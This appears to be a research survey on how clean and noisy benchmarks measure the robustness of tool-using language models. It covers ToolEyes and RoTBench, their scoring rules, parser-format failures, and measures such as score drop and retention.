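# Robustness and capability in tool-using language models: do clean benchmarks overstate reliability?

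## What do tests of tool use measure, and what makes an environment clean?

A large language model produces text, so it needs other software to look up a flight, change an order or read a live temperature. Developers connect it to that software through tool calls, which are structured requests in which the model names a piece of software (the tool) and supplies its parameters. An agent is a language model that makes tool calls and receives the results in a loop until it finishes a task. The agent software, which many authors call a scaffold or harness, shows the model the tools, reads its output and runs its calls.

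Researchers compare models' tool use with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored automatically. Most benchmarks present well-named tools, clear requests and services that behave as documented, and recent models can score close to 100% under those conditions. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured an average of 97.9% for seven models on simple tasks with nothing wrong in them. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed bug reports for popular agent software and found less orderly conditions. In one report, a model copied a user's typing error into a tool name, and the program crashed because no tool had that name. In another, the agent software froze when two servers offered tools with the same name.

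Researchers at Fudan University studied early on whether scores from orderly tests overstate how reliably the same models work amid such faults. They used the benchmark RoTBench, which corrupts the names of tools and parameters. Another of their benchmarks, ToolEyes, covers a wider variety of tools but tests models mainly without such faults. The answer depends on where a fault enters and on what the clean score is supposed to overstate.

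### One weather request

Suppose a user asks an assistant for today's weather in Paris. The agent software sends the model the request and a list of tools, each described by a schema with a name, a description and a list of parameters. In the example schema in *Function Calling with OpenAI* (2025), the name is get_weather, the description is "Get the current weather for a location", and the one required parameter is a location, given as a city name or coordinates. The model does not see the tool's code. According to the documentation of Modular, a company that makes software for running models, the model uses the name to make the call and the description to judge when a call is appropriate.

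The model then outputs a call to get_weather with "Paris" as the location. In OpenAI's *function calling* guide, the application, not the model, runs the code. The application then sends the model the tool definitions and the original request again, along with the call and its result, and the model uses these to answer that it is 25 °C in Paris. A longer task repeats this cycle of call and result before the final answer, and one call often depends on what an earlier call returned.

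Noise is an unintended fault or variation in this exchange. It can enter through the tool list, before the model has done anything. Zheng and colleagues use 40 test tools, including their own get_weather, and change how tools are listed without changing how they work. In mild cases they replace a tool's name with a readable alias, and in severe ones with something like an internal code. They also rewrite descriptions to remove the phrases that match a request, or make neighbouring tools look alike, so that a model may confuse get_weather with get_temperature.

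The user's request can also cause problems. People mistype city names, ask indirectly ("Should I pack a coat for Paris?"), leave out the day, or change their minds mid-sentence. In these cases the tools all work, but the model has to figure out what the person wants.

The returned data can also be faulty, so a model that makes a correct call can still give a wrong answer. The temperature field may be renamed or missing, the value may be from yesterday or in Fahrenheit when the documentation specifies Celsius, or the response may include a record for Paris, Texas, alongside the correct one.

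Finally, the running service can fail by timing out, returning only part of a record or refusing access. The agent's next step should depend on the type of failure, since retrying often fixes a timeout but usually doesn't fix a missing permission. In such cases, Zheng and colleagues therefore score the final answer and also require the model to report whether the call succeeded, what kind of failure occurred and whether to try again, which they score too.

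These four entry points (tool list, request, returned data, running service) cover most of what researchers have tested, though they could be divided differently. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the benchmark ToolBench-X, adds a fifth between the model and the tool, where intermediate software may drop, rename or truncate the arguments of a correct call. In the weather example, the model sends "Paris", but the service receives an empty location and returns the weather for a default city, in a record that may look normal.

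Attackers can use all the same openings. They may plant instructions in a web page that an agent will read, or write a tool description designed to draw calls away from a rival. Attacks are a separate subject because an attacker looks for the input that does the most damage and tries another when the first fails. Timeouts aren't chosen this way, so it makes sense to average over them and ask how often an agent copes. An average over attacks gives little information about the one an adversary will pick. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, limiting reliability to natural variation and incidental faults. Some cases are close to the boundary. Zhou and colleagues test models on tools whose names end in "_Fast" or "_Budget" while their descriptions list a higher cost, a mismatch that a careless developer could produce as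 easily as a dishonest one.

### What the standard benchmarks leave out

A clean environment is a test setting with meaningful tool names, clear requests and tools that return what their documentation says they will. Three well-known benchmarks come close to this, some closer than others.

In the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, a model receives a request and a set of functions and must write the correct call or calls, or none if no function fits. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, check many of these calls with a parser, which breaks the model's output into a tree of names and arguments. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), which uses the benchmark, this check ignores harmless differences in format or argument order but counts a wrong data type as an error. The survey *Agentic Tool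 Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the benchmark as emphasizing the choice of function, the filling of arguments and output that fits the schema. Checking the text of a call requires no running service, so timeouts and stale data can't occur. Later versions of BFCL include tasks with several dependent steps, and according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* page, the fourth adds web search, memory and sensitivity to format. Tian and colleagues marked versions one to three as covering none of the five tool faults on their own list.

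*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent as a customer-service worker who talks to a customer, follows a written policy and uses tools to change a shop's or an airline's database. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A second language model plays the customer, so the customer's wording varies naturally from run to run. The rest of the environment is deliberately clean. The tools are deterministic Python functions, and their errors are documented responses to bad calls, such as entering a payment method the customer does not have. Yao and colleagues also rewrote each customer's instructions until they found no ambiguity left, running every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspecting those that nearly always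 failed. They did this because automatic scoring works only if there is exactly one right outcome, but the rewriting also removed vague and self-contradicting customers from the test. The simulated customer may be unrealistic in other ways too, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that such simulated users are unreliable proxies for human ones.

GAIA consists of 466 questions that a person can answer with patience and a web browser, such as how many patients a particular clinical trial on acne enrolled. Each question has one short answer, and *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) leaves the choice of tools to the system under test. The environment is not clean, because the agent works on the open web, where pages move and servers fail. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats the correctness of a GAIA answer as random, partly because the search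 results are live and the same question can come out right on one run and wrong on the next. But nobody introduces these faults deliberately or records them. If an agent misses a question, we can't tell from the score whether it reasoned badly or met a dead link, and there is no fault-free run of the same question to compare with.

Many other web benchmarks avoid that problem by not using the live web. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) point out in *WAREX* that these benchmarks run in containers or on stable networks where websites behave the same way every time, while real connections have faults at the client, the server and in between.

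### Capability, robustness and reliability

Capability is the share of tasks a model completes in the clean environment. Robustness is how little that share falls when noise is added to the same tasks. Reliability is dependable performance in use, which includes both robustness and getting the same result on repeated runs of a task. An agent that completes 70% of tasks with or without noise is robust, but it is still unreliable if it completes a different 70% each time. Yao and colleagues proposed measuring this consistency with pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed.

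Other definitions of reliability are broader. Rabanser and colleagues borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering and divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety, in the narrow sense of limited damage when something goes wrong. In engineering generally, reliability means performing an intended function over a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply that definition to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* and conclude that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability. This seems right, even for noisy benchmarks. Including faulty tasks covers more conditions, but the score is still an average over a test set, with no stated period of use.

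### The same agent under two sets of rules

Tian and colleagues give the comparison between clean and noisy tests a formal statement. They describe an agent's surroundings by a set of states S, a set of actions A that includes tool calls, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ after action a. Under the clean rule P0, a valid call of a tool always returns the output that the documentation promises. Under the noisy rule Ph it may not. Take one fixed policy π, meaning one way of choosing actions, and write V(P) for its expected score under rule P. The loss from noise is then

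V(P0) − V(Ph).

When each task counts as either solved or failed, V is the success rate. π must stay fixed, meaning that the model, its instructions and the agent software are the same in both environments. If any of them changes, the difference in V reflects that change as well as the noise.

A hypothetical example shows what the subtraction can detect. Two agents each answer 95% of weather requests correctly under P0. Under Ph, every call has a 20% chance of timing out, independently of the others. One agent gives up at the first timeout, so its success rate falls to 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. The other retries once, so it fails to get a result only 4% of the time and still succeeds on 91% of requests. If the task needs four calls in a row and the clean score is still 95%, the agent that gives up finishes 39% of tasks and the one that retries finishes about 81%. V(P0) is the same for both agents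 in each case. A clean test cannot distinguish them, however many tasks it contains, because they differ only in how they handle timeouts and a clean test has none.

An agent can see when a timeout has occurred, but Tian and colleagues stress that much of the noisy environment is hidden. A returned record may not show, for example, that one of its fields is out of date. The best policy under Ph may therefore differ from the best policy under P0. Checking every temperature against a second source takes time and gains nothing when all sources are correct by construction, but it may be worth the time when one in ten is wrong. A developer who tunes an agent only on clean tests has no reason to keep the check.

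P0 and Ph describe how the environment responds to an action, so they fit bad data and failing services best. They fit misspelt requests and misleading tool names less well, because these are present before the agent acts. Zhou and colleagues use a broader model that allows noise in four places: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, the descriptions it uses to choose among tools, and the transitions. The subtraction also applies to this model if P0 stands for the whole clean environment and Ph for the whole noisy one.

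How to read the result also depends on whether the noise is solvable, meaning that it makes a task harder but leaves at least one way to the correct answer, such as a retry, a fallback tool or a second source. If a weather service is down for good and no other source has the data, no agent can report the temperature, and the honest response is to say so. A benchmark that marks this response as a failure will show a large drop in scores whatever the agent does.

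### Points lost and share kept

Two common measures of the loss are the drop, which is the clean score minus the noisy score in percentage points, and retention, which is the noisy score divided by the clean score. They can rank models differently. A model that goes from 90% to 60% loses 30 points and keeps 67% of its clean score, while one that goes from 40% to 20% loses 20 points and keeps 50%. The weaker model is therefore more robust by drop but less robust by retention.

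The drop equals the clean score multiplied by one minus retention, the fraction of the clean score that the model keeps. A model with a clean score of 40% cannot lose more than 40 points, so a small drop may reflect only a low starting point. Retention corrects for this, but when the clean score is very low, a few tasks can change the ratio a lot.

Such disagreement also occurs in published results. The table lists the invented pair alongside two models that *AgentRobustBench* tested on tasks with misleading information about the tools.

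| Model | Clean score | Noisy score | Drop (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 | 67% |
| Invented model B | 40.0% | 20.0% | 20.0 | 50% |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9% | 27.0% | 50.9 | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.8% | 14.6% | 37.2 | 28% |

LoopTool-32B, a model trained specifically for tool use, has both the larger drop and the higher retention. The difference in retention is small and could be chance, since the benchmark has 199 clean tasks and the uncertainty on each drop is about seven points either way. The clean score also includes tasks from ToolEyes, which have no version with misleading tool information, so some of the drop may come from the change of tasks.

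Published figures also differ in which measure they use and how they calculate it. Zheng and colleagues report the drop, after averaging the noisy score over light, medium and heavy faults in equal parts, so a different mix of severities would give the same model a different drop. Rabanser and colleagues report retention and cap it at 1, which hides the occasional gain under noise. MUA-RL-32B, another tool-use model in *AgentRobustBench*, scored one point higher when Zhou and colleagues added decoy tools. That gain is well within the range of chance, and with the cap it would count as no loss. Neither measure replaces the noisy score itself. Model A, with a noisy score of 60% against 20%, is the better choice for anyone who expects these faults, whichever model counts as more robust.

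### Three claims in one word

"Clean benchmarks overstate reliability" can mean that they overstate the level of success, because the same model does worse on the same tasks once faults appear. The drop in score measures this directly. It can also mean that they rank models wrongly, so the top model on a clean test is not the best under noise. Or it can mean that they lead to bad deployment decisions, because someone relies on a clean score to deploy an agent that should not have been deployed.

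Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. If noise lowers every model's score by 20 points, clean scores overstate the level but still rank the models correctly. If one model falls from 90% to 70% and another from 88% to 75%, the clean ranking is wrong too. The effect on a decision depends on the success rate required. If a company requires 80%, a model that falls from 98% to 85% still qualifies, while one that falls only from 81% to 78% no longer does.

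The decision to deploy also depends on how often faults occur in use, which neither score measures. Zhou and colleagues inject a service error into every task in the relevant part of their test, which is a sensible way to find out how models respond but does not imitate ordinary traffic. If a share q of real tasks meets a fault, and the tasks are otherwise like those in the benchmark, expected success is (1 − q) × clean score + q × noisy score. For the model that scores 90% on clean tasks and 60% on noisy ones, that gives 88.5% when one task in twenty is affected and 75% when half are. How much harm a failure does also matters. A wrong temperature is a nuisance, but an airline agent that cancels the wrong booking at the same rate may not be worth running.

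## What does ToolEyes show about tool use in realistic scenarios?

BFCL checks many calls without running them, and τ-bench simulates a shop and an airline. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to get closer to ordinary use in *ToolEyes*, with working tools and requests from people who know the field. They also didn't assume that each request has a single correct call, because two search engines may serve a request equally well and a weather service's results change daily. The paper appeared at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in January 2025. Newer models have long since replaced the ten they tested, so the scores are out of date, but some of the measurement problems behind them persist.

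The benchmark has seven scenarios: text generation, data understanding (such as naming the emotion in a passage), real-time search, application manipulation (running code, handling files, sending email), personal life (recipes, jobs, travel), information retrieval from databases, and financial transactions. They contain 568 tools, from 26 for data understanding to 164 each for personal life and application manipulation. Professionals from each field read the documentation for a group of related tools and wrote requests that those tools could serve. This produced 382 requests, between 45 and 70 per scenario. One request was for the distance between Bangkok and Phitsanulok, and another was for a summary of the financial markets in Germany.

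Models had to answer in the ReAct format. In each turn, the model wrote a short thought after the keyword "Thought", a tool name after "Action" and the parameters after "Action Input". A parser extracted these from the text and passed the call to the tool. The model had at most nine turns to finish.

### Five scores for each request

Ye and colleagues give each interaction five scores between 0 and 1. In the table, N is the number of turns in which the model tries to call a tool, and R is the number of those turns that follow the format the parser can read.

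| Score | Formula | Set by rule | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format alignment | R / N | all of it | nothing |
| Intent comprehension | a single mark | nothing | all of it |
| Behaviour planning | validity × integrity | nothing | both marks |
| Tool selection | sum of (reality × match) over readable turns, divided by R | reality | match |
| Answer organisation | pass × quality | pass | quality |

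ToolEyes scores intent comprehension by whether the model's thoughts stay on the user's need and adapt to new information. In the planning score, validity measures whether the thoughts sum up progress and plan the next step, and integrity measures their grammar and logic. The reality score is 1 if the tool exists and the parameters fit its documentation, and 0 otherwise. The match score rates how well the chosen tool suits the stated thought. The pass score is 1 if the model answers within nine turns, and the quality score rates the answer.

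The overall ToolEyes score is the unweighted average of its five component scores, so a score of 70 does not mean that a model completes 70% of its tasks.

An average of this kind can also be high when one stage fails. A model that does everything else perfectly but never delivers an answer would score 80%. If a model writes nine calls and the parser can read only one, which is correct, its format alignment is 11% but its tool selection is 100%, because the tool selection formula divides by the number of readable turns.

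GPT-4, the best of the ten models, scored 70.31 overall but 35.70 for planning, so its other four scores averaged about 79. Ye and colleagues conclude that limited thinking skills hold back tool use in every model they tested. The planning score makes the weakness look worse than it is, because it is the product of two marks, and six out of ten on both gives only 36%. The marking is also severe. In one published example, a user wants information about Amazon's stock, and the model calls a suitable tool and reports the price, the market value and several other figures. GPT-4 as judge gave this 3 out of 10 for validity and 5 for integrity, or 15% for planning, partly because the model's thoughts had not mentioned an access key or spelled out the next step. Yet the instructions had told the models to keep their thoughts to three sentences at most.

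Ye and colleagues checked the GPT-4 judge against three annotators, who compared 200 pairs of interactions. The annotators' majority view agreed with GPT-4's preference more than 83.5% of the time on every judged score. This supports using the scores to rank models, but it doesn't show whether 35.70 is the right level, because the annotators chose the better interaction in each pair without rating how good either was. The intent and planning scores also have a correlation of 0.97, so the average may count much the same thing twice.

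### Differences between models and scenarios

| Model | All scenarios | Text generation | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.31 | 80.24 | 61.58 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 59.61 | 63.25 | 52.86 |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v2 | 56.30 | 72.90 | 48.00 |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v1 | 41.61 | 49.33 | 38.88 |
| Text-davinci-003 | 39.71 | 48.56 | 36.65 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 38.76 | 51.53 | 27.78 |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 24.27 | 25.76 | 20.22 |
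| LLaMA-2-chat-13B | 17.98 | 19.97 | 15.57 |
| LLaMA-2-chat-7B | 13.59 | 15.33 | 8.33 |
| LLaMA-2-chat-70B | 5.29 | 3.84 | 4.40 |

ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v2, a small model that researchers at Tsinghua University trained on examples of tool use, reached 80% of GPT-4's score. It beat GPT-3.5-turbo in text generation but lost to it in the other six scenarios. A buyer who wanted a writing assistant and compared these two models by overall average would have picked GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker one at text generation, even if every tool worked.

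Nine of the ten models did better in text generation than in finance, and for GPT-4 the difference was almost 19 points. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model can often pass on a text tool's output as it is, whereas financial tools return a lot of irrelevant data that the model must sift through. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the scenarios also differ in their requests and tools.

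Comparisons between groups of models also need care, because the LLaMA-2-chat and Vicuna models had five worked examples in their instructions and the others had none. Without examples, Text-davinci-003 scored about the same as Vicuna-1.5-7B, but with five it scored 15 points higher than Vicuna-1.5-7B.

### Why the largest LLaMA model came last

LLaMA-2-chat, a family of open models that Meta tuned for conversation, scored 13.59 with 7 billion parameters, 17.98 with 13 billion and 5.29 with 70 billion. Researchers usually expect larger models to do better, so Ye and colleagues looked at why the largest one scored lowest.

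One request was to compare how often Canadians search for coffee and for milk. The 70B model picked a Google Trends tool and wrote out its parameters, but after the closing brace it added a sentence asking for an answer in the format above. The parameters must stand alone, so an extra sentence can prevent the parser from extracting the call, and then no tool runs. Larger models added such sentences more often, and the 70B model's interactions failed completely in 91% of the tests. Ye and colleagues attribute these additions to training on dialogue, and they add that the models' core abilities improved with size.

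The figures fit that reading. If the failed interactions scored zero on everything, the remaining 9% must have averaged about 59, close to GPT-3.5-turbo's score over all tasks. Those 9% may have been easy requests, so this is only a rough indication, but it suggests that the model has some idea how to use tools.

The Vicuna-1.5 models, which the research group LMSYS derived from LLaMA-2, had a similar problem. They tended to put a backslash before each underscore in a tool's name, so the name no longer matched any tool in the library. The 13B model did this more than the 7B model. It named an existing tool with fitting parameters in 52% of readable turns, compared with 63% for the 7B model, even though its choices suited its stated thoughts slightly better (93% compared with 89%). A line of code that strips the backslashes would remove much of the 11-point gap.

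### The model or its fit with the software?

*T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark from the same period, found the opposite trend. It tested planning, tool choice and other steps separately, and LLaMA-2 scored 27.4, 37.3 and 53.0 at the same three sizes. The researchers had noticed that unreadable replies distorted the scores of weaker models, so they graded most steps twice, once in a simple text format and once in JSON, a stricter data format. The 70B model beat the 7B model in both formats on every step graded twice. The tasks differ from those in ToolEyes, so the comparison is not controlled, but it counts against a general rule that larger LLaMA models use tools worse.

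The choice of format also affects scores. In the part of T-Eval that asks a model to write out a given call, Qwen-72B scored 98.3 in JSON and 27.8 in the simple format. Johnson and Pain (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, replaced JSON calls with ordinary language and measured an average accuracy gain of 18.4 points across ten models. A rigid format may therefore reduce a model's accuracy even when the parser can read every call.

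The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment that held the model fixed. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a set of simple BFCL tasks and changed only the parser and the template, which lays out the tools and the expected form of a call for the model. The model scored 0.00 with a documented but mismatched pair and 0.96 with a matching pair. Across 200 requests, replacing the template alone or the parser alone recovered no calls, while replacing both recovered 196. Wang and Sang then ran a more tolerant extractor over the 100 replies that had scored 0.00, and 92 of the calls it found passed the official check.

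They also reproduced something like the size effect. With the mismatched pair, the parser found no calls from Qwen2.5-Coder at any of five sizes, although replies containing something like a call rose from 0 in 100 for the smallest model to 80 in 100 for the largest. The measured score was the same at every size, so its error grew with model size. With newer Qwen3 models whose format matched, the parser missed at most 2 in 100. This is one family of models with one coding tool, and larger models do not always have more trouble with parsers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a program failed to extract answers to exam questions, a task without tools. On the science test GPQA, its reported failure rate rises from 4.9% for the 8B version of Apertus to 21.2% for the 70B version, but falls from 25.2% to 7.4% between the same sizes of Llama-3.

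But a better parser does not guarantee a better agent. When Wang and Sang made the same repair on τ-bench's retail tasks, executed calls rose from 0 to 636, but solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10 out of 115, which could be chance. LLaMA-2 also struggled outside ToolEyes. Styles, Miller and colleagues (2024) judged the office tasks in *WorkBench* by the final state of the calendar, email and other databases, and Llama2-70B completed 3% of them. They report that the weaker models' main errors came from context windows that were too small and from not following the ReAct format.

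The score of 5.29 therefore fairly describes LLaMA-2-chat-70B combined with this agent software, and nobody should have deployed that combination. But it is a nearly useless measure of how well the model understands tools. Following a format is a real skill, but when a model lacks it, a developer can often compensate with a few lines of code, which wouldn't fix a model that picks the wrong tool.

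Newer models still have this problem. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes a simulation of cooperating agents in which a strict parser rejected 309 replies from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 because they had prose before the JSON. A looser parser would have accepted 308 of them. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), which tests recruitment decisions without tools, only 34% of MiniMax-M3's 872 replies contained valid JSON, although all of them gave a clear verdict and 70% of the verdicts were correct.

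Some newer tests handle this better. Zhou and colleagues try several ways of reading a call before they mark it wrong, and they count replies without a readable call as a separate type of error. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) argues that agent software should not score a chat model's formatting habits as failures of tool use. When the software works with every model, the choice of model seems to matter more than the choice of software. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), changing the model while keeping the same agent software moved the pass rate by up to 16.8 points. Changing the software while keeping the same model moved it by 4.9 to 7.2 points, which is still enough to reorder models with similar scores.

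### Real tools in tidy conditions

ToolEyes has realistic tools and subjects, but Ye and colleagues removed most of the faults a developer would meet. They corrected the tools' names and wrote the documentation by hand. They left out tools that were unstable, cost more than $0.50 per call, or returned either nothing or more than 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text). The professionals had instructions to write clear, unambiguous requests, although they could omit some details. Live services may still have failed occasionally, but the scores do not separate those failures from the model's mistakes.

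Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, based their tasks on patterns in the untidy behavior of real users, and none of the 57 models they tested exceeded 15% accuracy. That figure can't be compared with a ToolEyes score because the tasks and the scoring both differ.

ToolEyes cannot measure the loss from noise, because no request has a faulty version to compare with the clean one. The 19-point gap between text generation and finance is a difference between tasks, and it would remain even if every tool worked perfectly. It still matters when choosing a model for financial work, because GPT-4 averages 70 overall but scores 62 in finance. Parser failures also complicate any later comparison, because a clean score of 5.29 leaves almost no room for a drop. RoTBench later added the faulty versions, reusing ToolEyes as its clean level.

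## What happened in RoTBench when tool and parameter names were corrupted?

*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave models each of 105 ToolEyes requests several times, first with the original tool and parameter names and then with misspelt, meaningless or swapped ones. The tools' functions and descriptions stayed the same, apart from some added parameters at one level.

RoTBench tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, both versions of ToolLLaMA-2-7B, and two versions of NexusRaven-13B, a model that Nexusflow built for writing function calls as code. The paper appeared in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and newer models have since replaced all six. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* lists both as ended on that day. The scores are for these old models, but later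 researchers have reused the benchmark's design.

### From 105 requests to 840 test cases

Ye and colleagues drew 15 requests at random from each of the seven ToolEyes scenarios. ToolEyes had no answer key, so they labelled the correct calls by hand. A program can then score every answer, but a model gets no credit for picking a different, equally suitable tool.

The Clean level consists of these 105 requests with the original names. For example, the tool that predicts people's ages from their first names is called predict_age.

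The Slight level imitates typing errors. Ye and colleagues inserted, dropped or replaced characters, changing up to a third of a name. They corrupted the names of a random half of the available tools in one set of 105 cases, and the names of a random half of each tool's parameters in a separate set of 105. For example, predict_age became predOict_aTge, get_activity_by_type became get_activty_by_ye, and a parameter called commands became Nommands.

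At the Medium level, the names lose their meaning. Again, half the tools or half the parameters are renamed, with 105 cases of each. Each selected name is equally likely to be reversed or replaced with a random string of up to 10 characters for a tool and 5 for a parameter. The get_weather tool from the first section might become rehtaew_teg or something like ABC, the name of a weather tool in the paper's illustration.

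The Heavy level makes names misleading. In 105 cases, Ye and colleagues shuffled all the tool names, so a tool that runs code might be called get_weather and the real weather tool predict_age. In the other 105 cases, they chose half the tools and either shuffled the parameter names or added a compulsory parameter, each with a probability of 50%. An added parameter has a random name and a description that gives the exact string to enter, which is up to three characters long. For example, a weather tool might require a parameter called qxv with the value "abc".

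Each of the 105 cases in the Union level makes one change to tool names and one to parameter names, both drawn at random from the three previous levels. For example, the weather tool might be called rehtaew_teg and have a parameter called locaton. The five levels together contain 840 cases.

The levels also differ in how often they change the correct tool's name. In Slight and Medium, only half the cases involve tool names, and only half the tools are renamed in those cases, so the correct tool is renamed in about one case in four. In Heavy, the shuffle covers every tool, so the correct tool is renamed in about one case in two. A larger loss in Heavy than in Medium is therefore partly due to more frequent noise, not just more severe noise.

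### Three scores for one call

Models answered in the ReAct format that ToolEyes used, except the NexusRaven models, which had their own templates. In the main test, Ye and colleagues scored only the first call, because they considered longer interactions too hard to compare. Each case gets three scores of 0 or 1:

- Tool selection = 1 if the model names the labelled tool, and otherwise 0.
- Parameter identification = tool selection × (1 if the set of parameter names is exactly right, and otherwise 0).
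- Content filling = parameter identification × (1 if every value is right, and otherwise 0).

Suppose the right call is get_weather with the location set to Paris. A model that calls get_temperature with the location set to Paris scores 0 for the tool, 0 for the parameter and 0 for the value, even though its parameter and value would have been right for get_weather. If it picks get_weather but names the parameter city, it scores 1, 0 and 0. If it gets the tool and parameter right but sets the value to London, it scores 1, 1 and 0.

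An early error thus sets all later scores to zero. Ye and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a tool call either succeeds or fails, and one small mistake can make it fail. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025), which also evaluates models on RoTBench, keeps the same rule. The rule makes the content-filling score easier to interpret than the ToolEyes average, because the score is the percentage of first calls that are correct in every part. But it also makes the three scores overlap. If a model fails to select the right tool in 20 more cases, its parameter score can fall too, even if it handles parameters as well as before.

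### Results for six models and three students

Three students did the same task as the models, to check that people could still solve it after the names had changed. The table gives each score as a percentage, first in Clean and then in Union.

| | Tool selection | Parameter identification | Content filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.0 → 58.1 | 52.4 → 39.1 | 40.0 → 30.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.2 → 53.3 | 47.6 → 27.6 | 30.5 → 18.1 |
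| NexusRaven-13B-v2 | 73.3 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 37.1 | 37.1 → 22.9 |
| NexusRaven-13B-v1 | 55.2 → 42.9 | 15.2 → 11.4 | 1.9 → 1.9 |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v2 | 70.5 → 43.8 | 43.8 → 27.6 | 25.7 → 16.2 |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v1 | 66.7 → 44.8 | 45.7 → 35.2 | 28.6 → 16.2 |
| Average of the six models | 70.2 → 49.8 | 43.5 → 29.7 | 27.3 → 17.6 |
| Students | 88.6 → 85.7 | 88.6 → 82.9 | 74.3 → 71.4 |

GPT-4's tool selection fell from 80.00% to 58.10%, while the students' fell only from 88.57% to 85.71%. The six models lost 20.32 points on average and at least 12 points each, so the result doesn't depend on one weak model.

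The students' results are good evidence that the tasks could still be solved with corrupted names, since the descriptions contained enough information for people to find the right tool. The results also give a more realistic maximum than 100%. Even with clean names, the students matched the labelled call completely only 74% of the time, so GPT-4's 40% is a little over half of what people achieved. But the student figures are all whole multiples of 1/35, so their loss of 2.86 points in tool selection could be a single answer.

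The models lost a larger share of their score in content filling than in tool selection, keeping 65% compared with 71%. The average drop in points was smaller for content filling (9.7, compared with 20.3) because the models started from a much lower score. NexusRaven-13B-v1 lost nothing in content filling, but it got only 2 of 105 calls completely right in both Clean and Union, so we can't judge its robustness from the unchanged score. The other five models' content-filling scores varied across the five levels by more than chance would explain, according to Ye and colleagues' significance test.

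Clean scores overstated how well all these models choose tools under noise, but they ranked the models fairly well. On content filling, the six models are in the same order in Clean and Union, except that the two versions of ToolLLaMA tie in Union. GPT-4 scored highest in both, so someone relying on the clean scores would have picked the best model but expected too many correct calls if their tools had corrupted names like these. RoTBench does not measure how often such names occur in practice. Developers can correct the names of their own tools but have less control over tools that other companies supply.

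Scores did not fall steadily from Clean to Union. The models' average for tool selection was 64.8% in Slight, 66.0% in Medium and 52.1% in Heavy. GPT-4 scored higher in Medium (84.3%) than in Clean, but lower in Slight (77.1%) than in Clean. Ye and colleagues attribute its low score in Slight to the model automatically correcting names, such as writing predict_age when the tool is now called predOict_aTge.

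The averages also hide differences between subjects. GPT-4 selected the right tool for 13 of 15 text-generation requests in Clean but only 7 in Union. For data understanding it got 13 right both times. The two clean scores were equal, so they gave no sign of this difference. With 15 requests per subject, though, a few answers make a large difference. (The scenario scores also average about two points less than GPT-4's overall scores in both Clean and Union, so the published figures do not match exactly, but the drop is the same.)

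Noise appeared to help ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v1 in one scenario, application manipulation, where it completed 3 of 15 first calls correctly with clean names and 6 of 15 in Union. Ye and colleagues explain that this model does well when few tools are available. That may explain its performance in this scenario, but not a gain from Clean to Union, since both present the same tools. The gain is only three answers, so it could easily be chance.

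### Why swapped tool names did the most damage

Ye and colleagues also compared cases with altered tool names to cases with altered parameter names. Altered tool names lowered the average score more at every stage. Altered parameter names made almost no difference to tool selection but did lower the later scores.

The scoring rule makes this comparison somewhat unequal. A model that picks the wrong tool because of a bad tool name loses all three points, while one misled by a bad parameter name keeps the point for tool selection. But the rule can't explain the whole difference, because the tool selection score also fell a lot, and no earlier step in the scoring could have lowered it.

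The published totals allow a rough estimate of how much swapping tool names hurt tool selection. GPT-4 selected the right tool in 126 of the 210 Heavy cases. If changing parameters did not affect its choice of tool, it would have been right in 84 of the 105 cases with changed parameters, as it was in Clean. That leaves 42 correct answers in the 105 cases with swapped tool names, or 40%. The same calculation gives about 34% for the average of the six models. These estimates are consistent with Ye and colleagues' report that models did worse on Heavy's swapped tool names than in Union.

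Union adds noise to tools and parameters at once, yet it was easier than Heavy, probably because of how its cases were drawn. If each of the three levels was equally likely to supply the change to the tool names, only about a third of the Union cases have swapped names. Under the same assumption as before, the average score on cases with altered tool names is about 59% in Slight, 62% in Medium and 34% in Heavy. The mean of these is 52%, close to the 49.8% that the models scored in Union, so combining the two kinds of noise seems to have made it only a little harder to choose the right tool.

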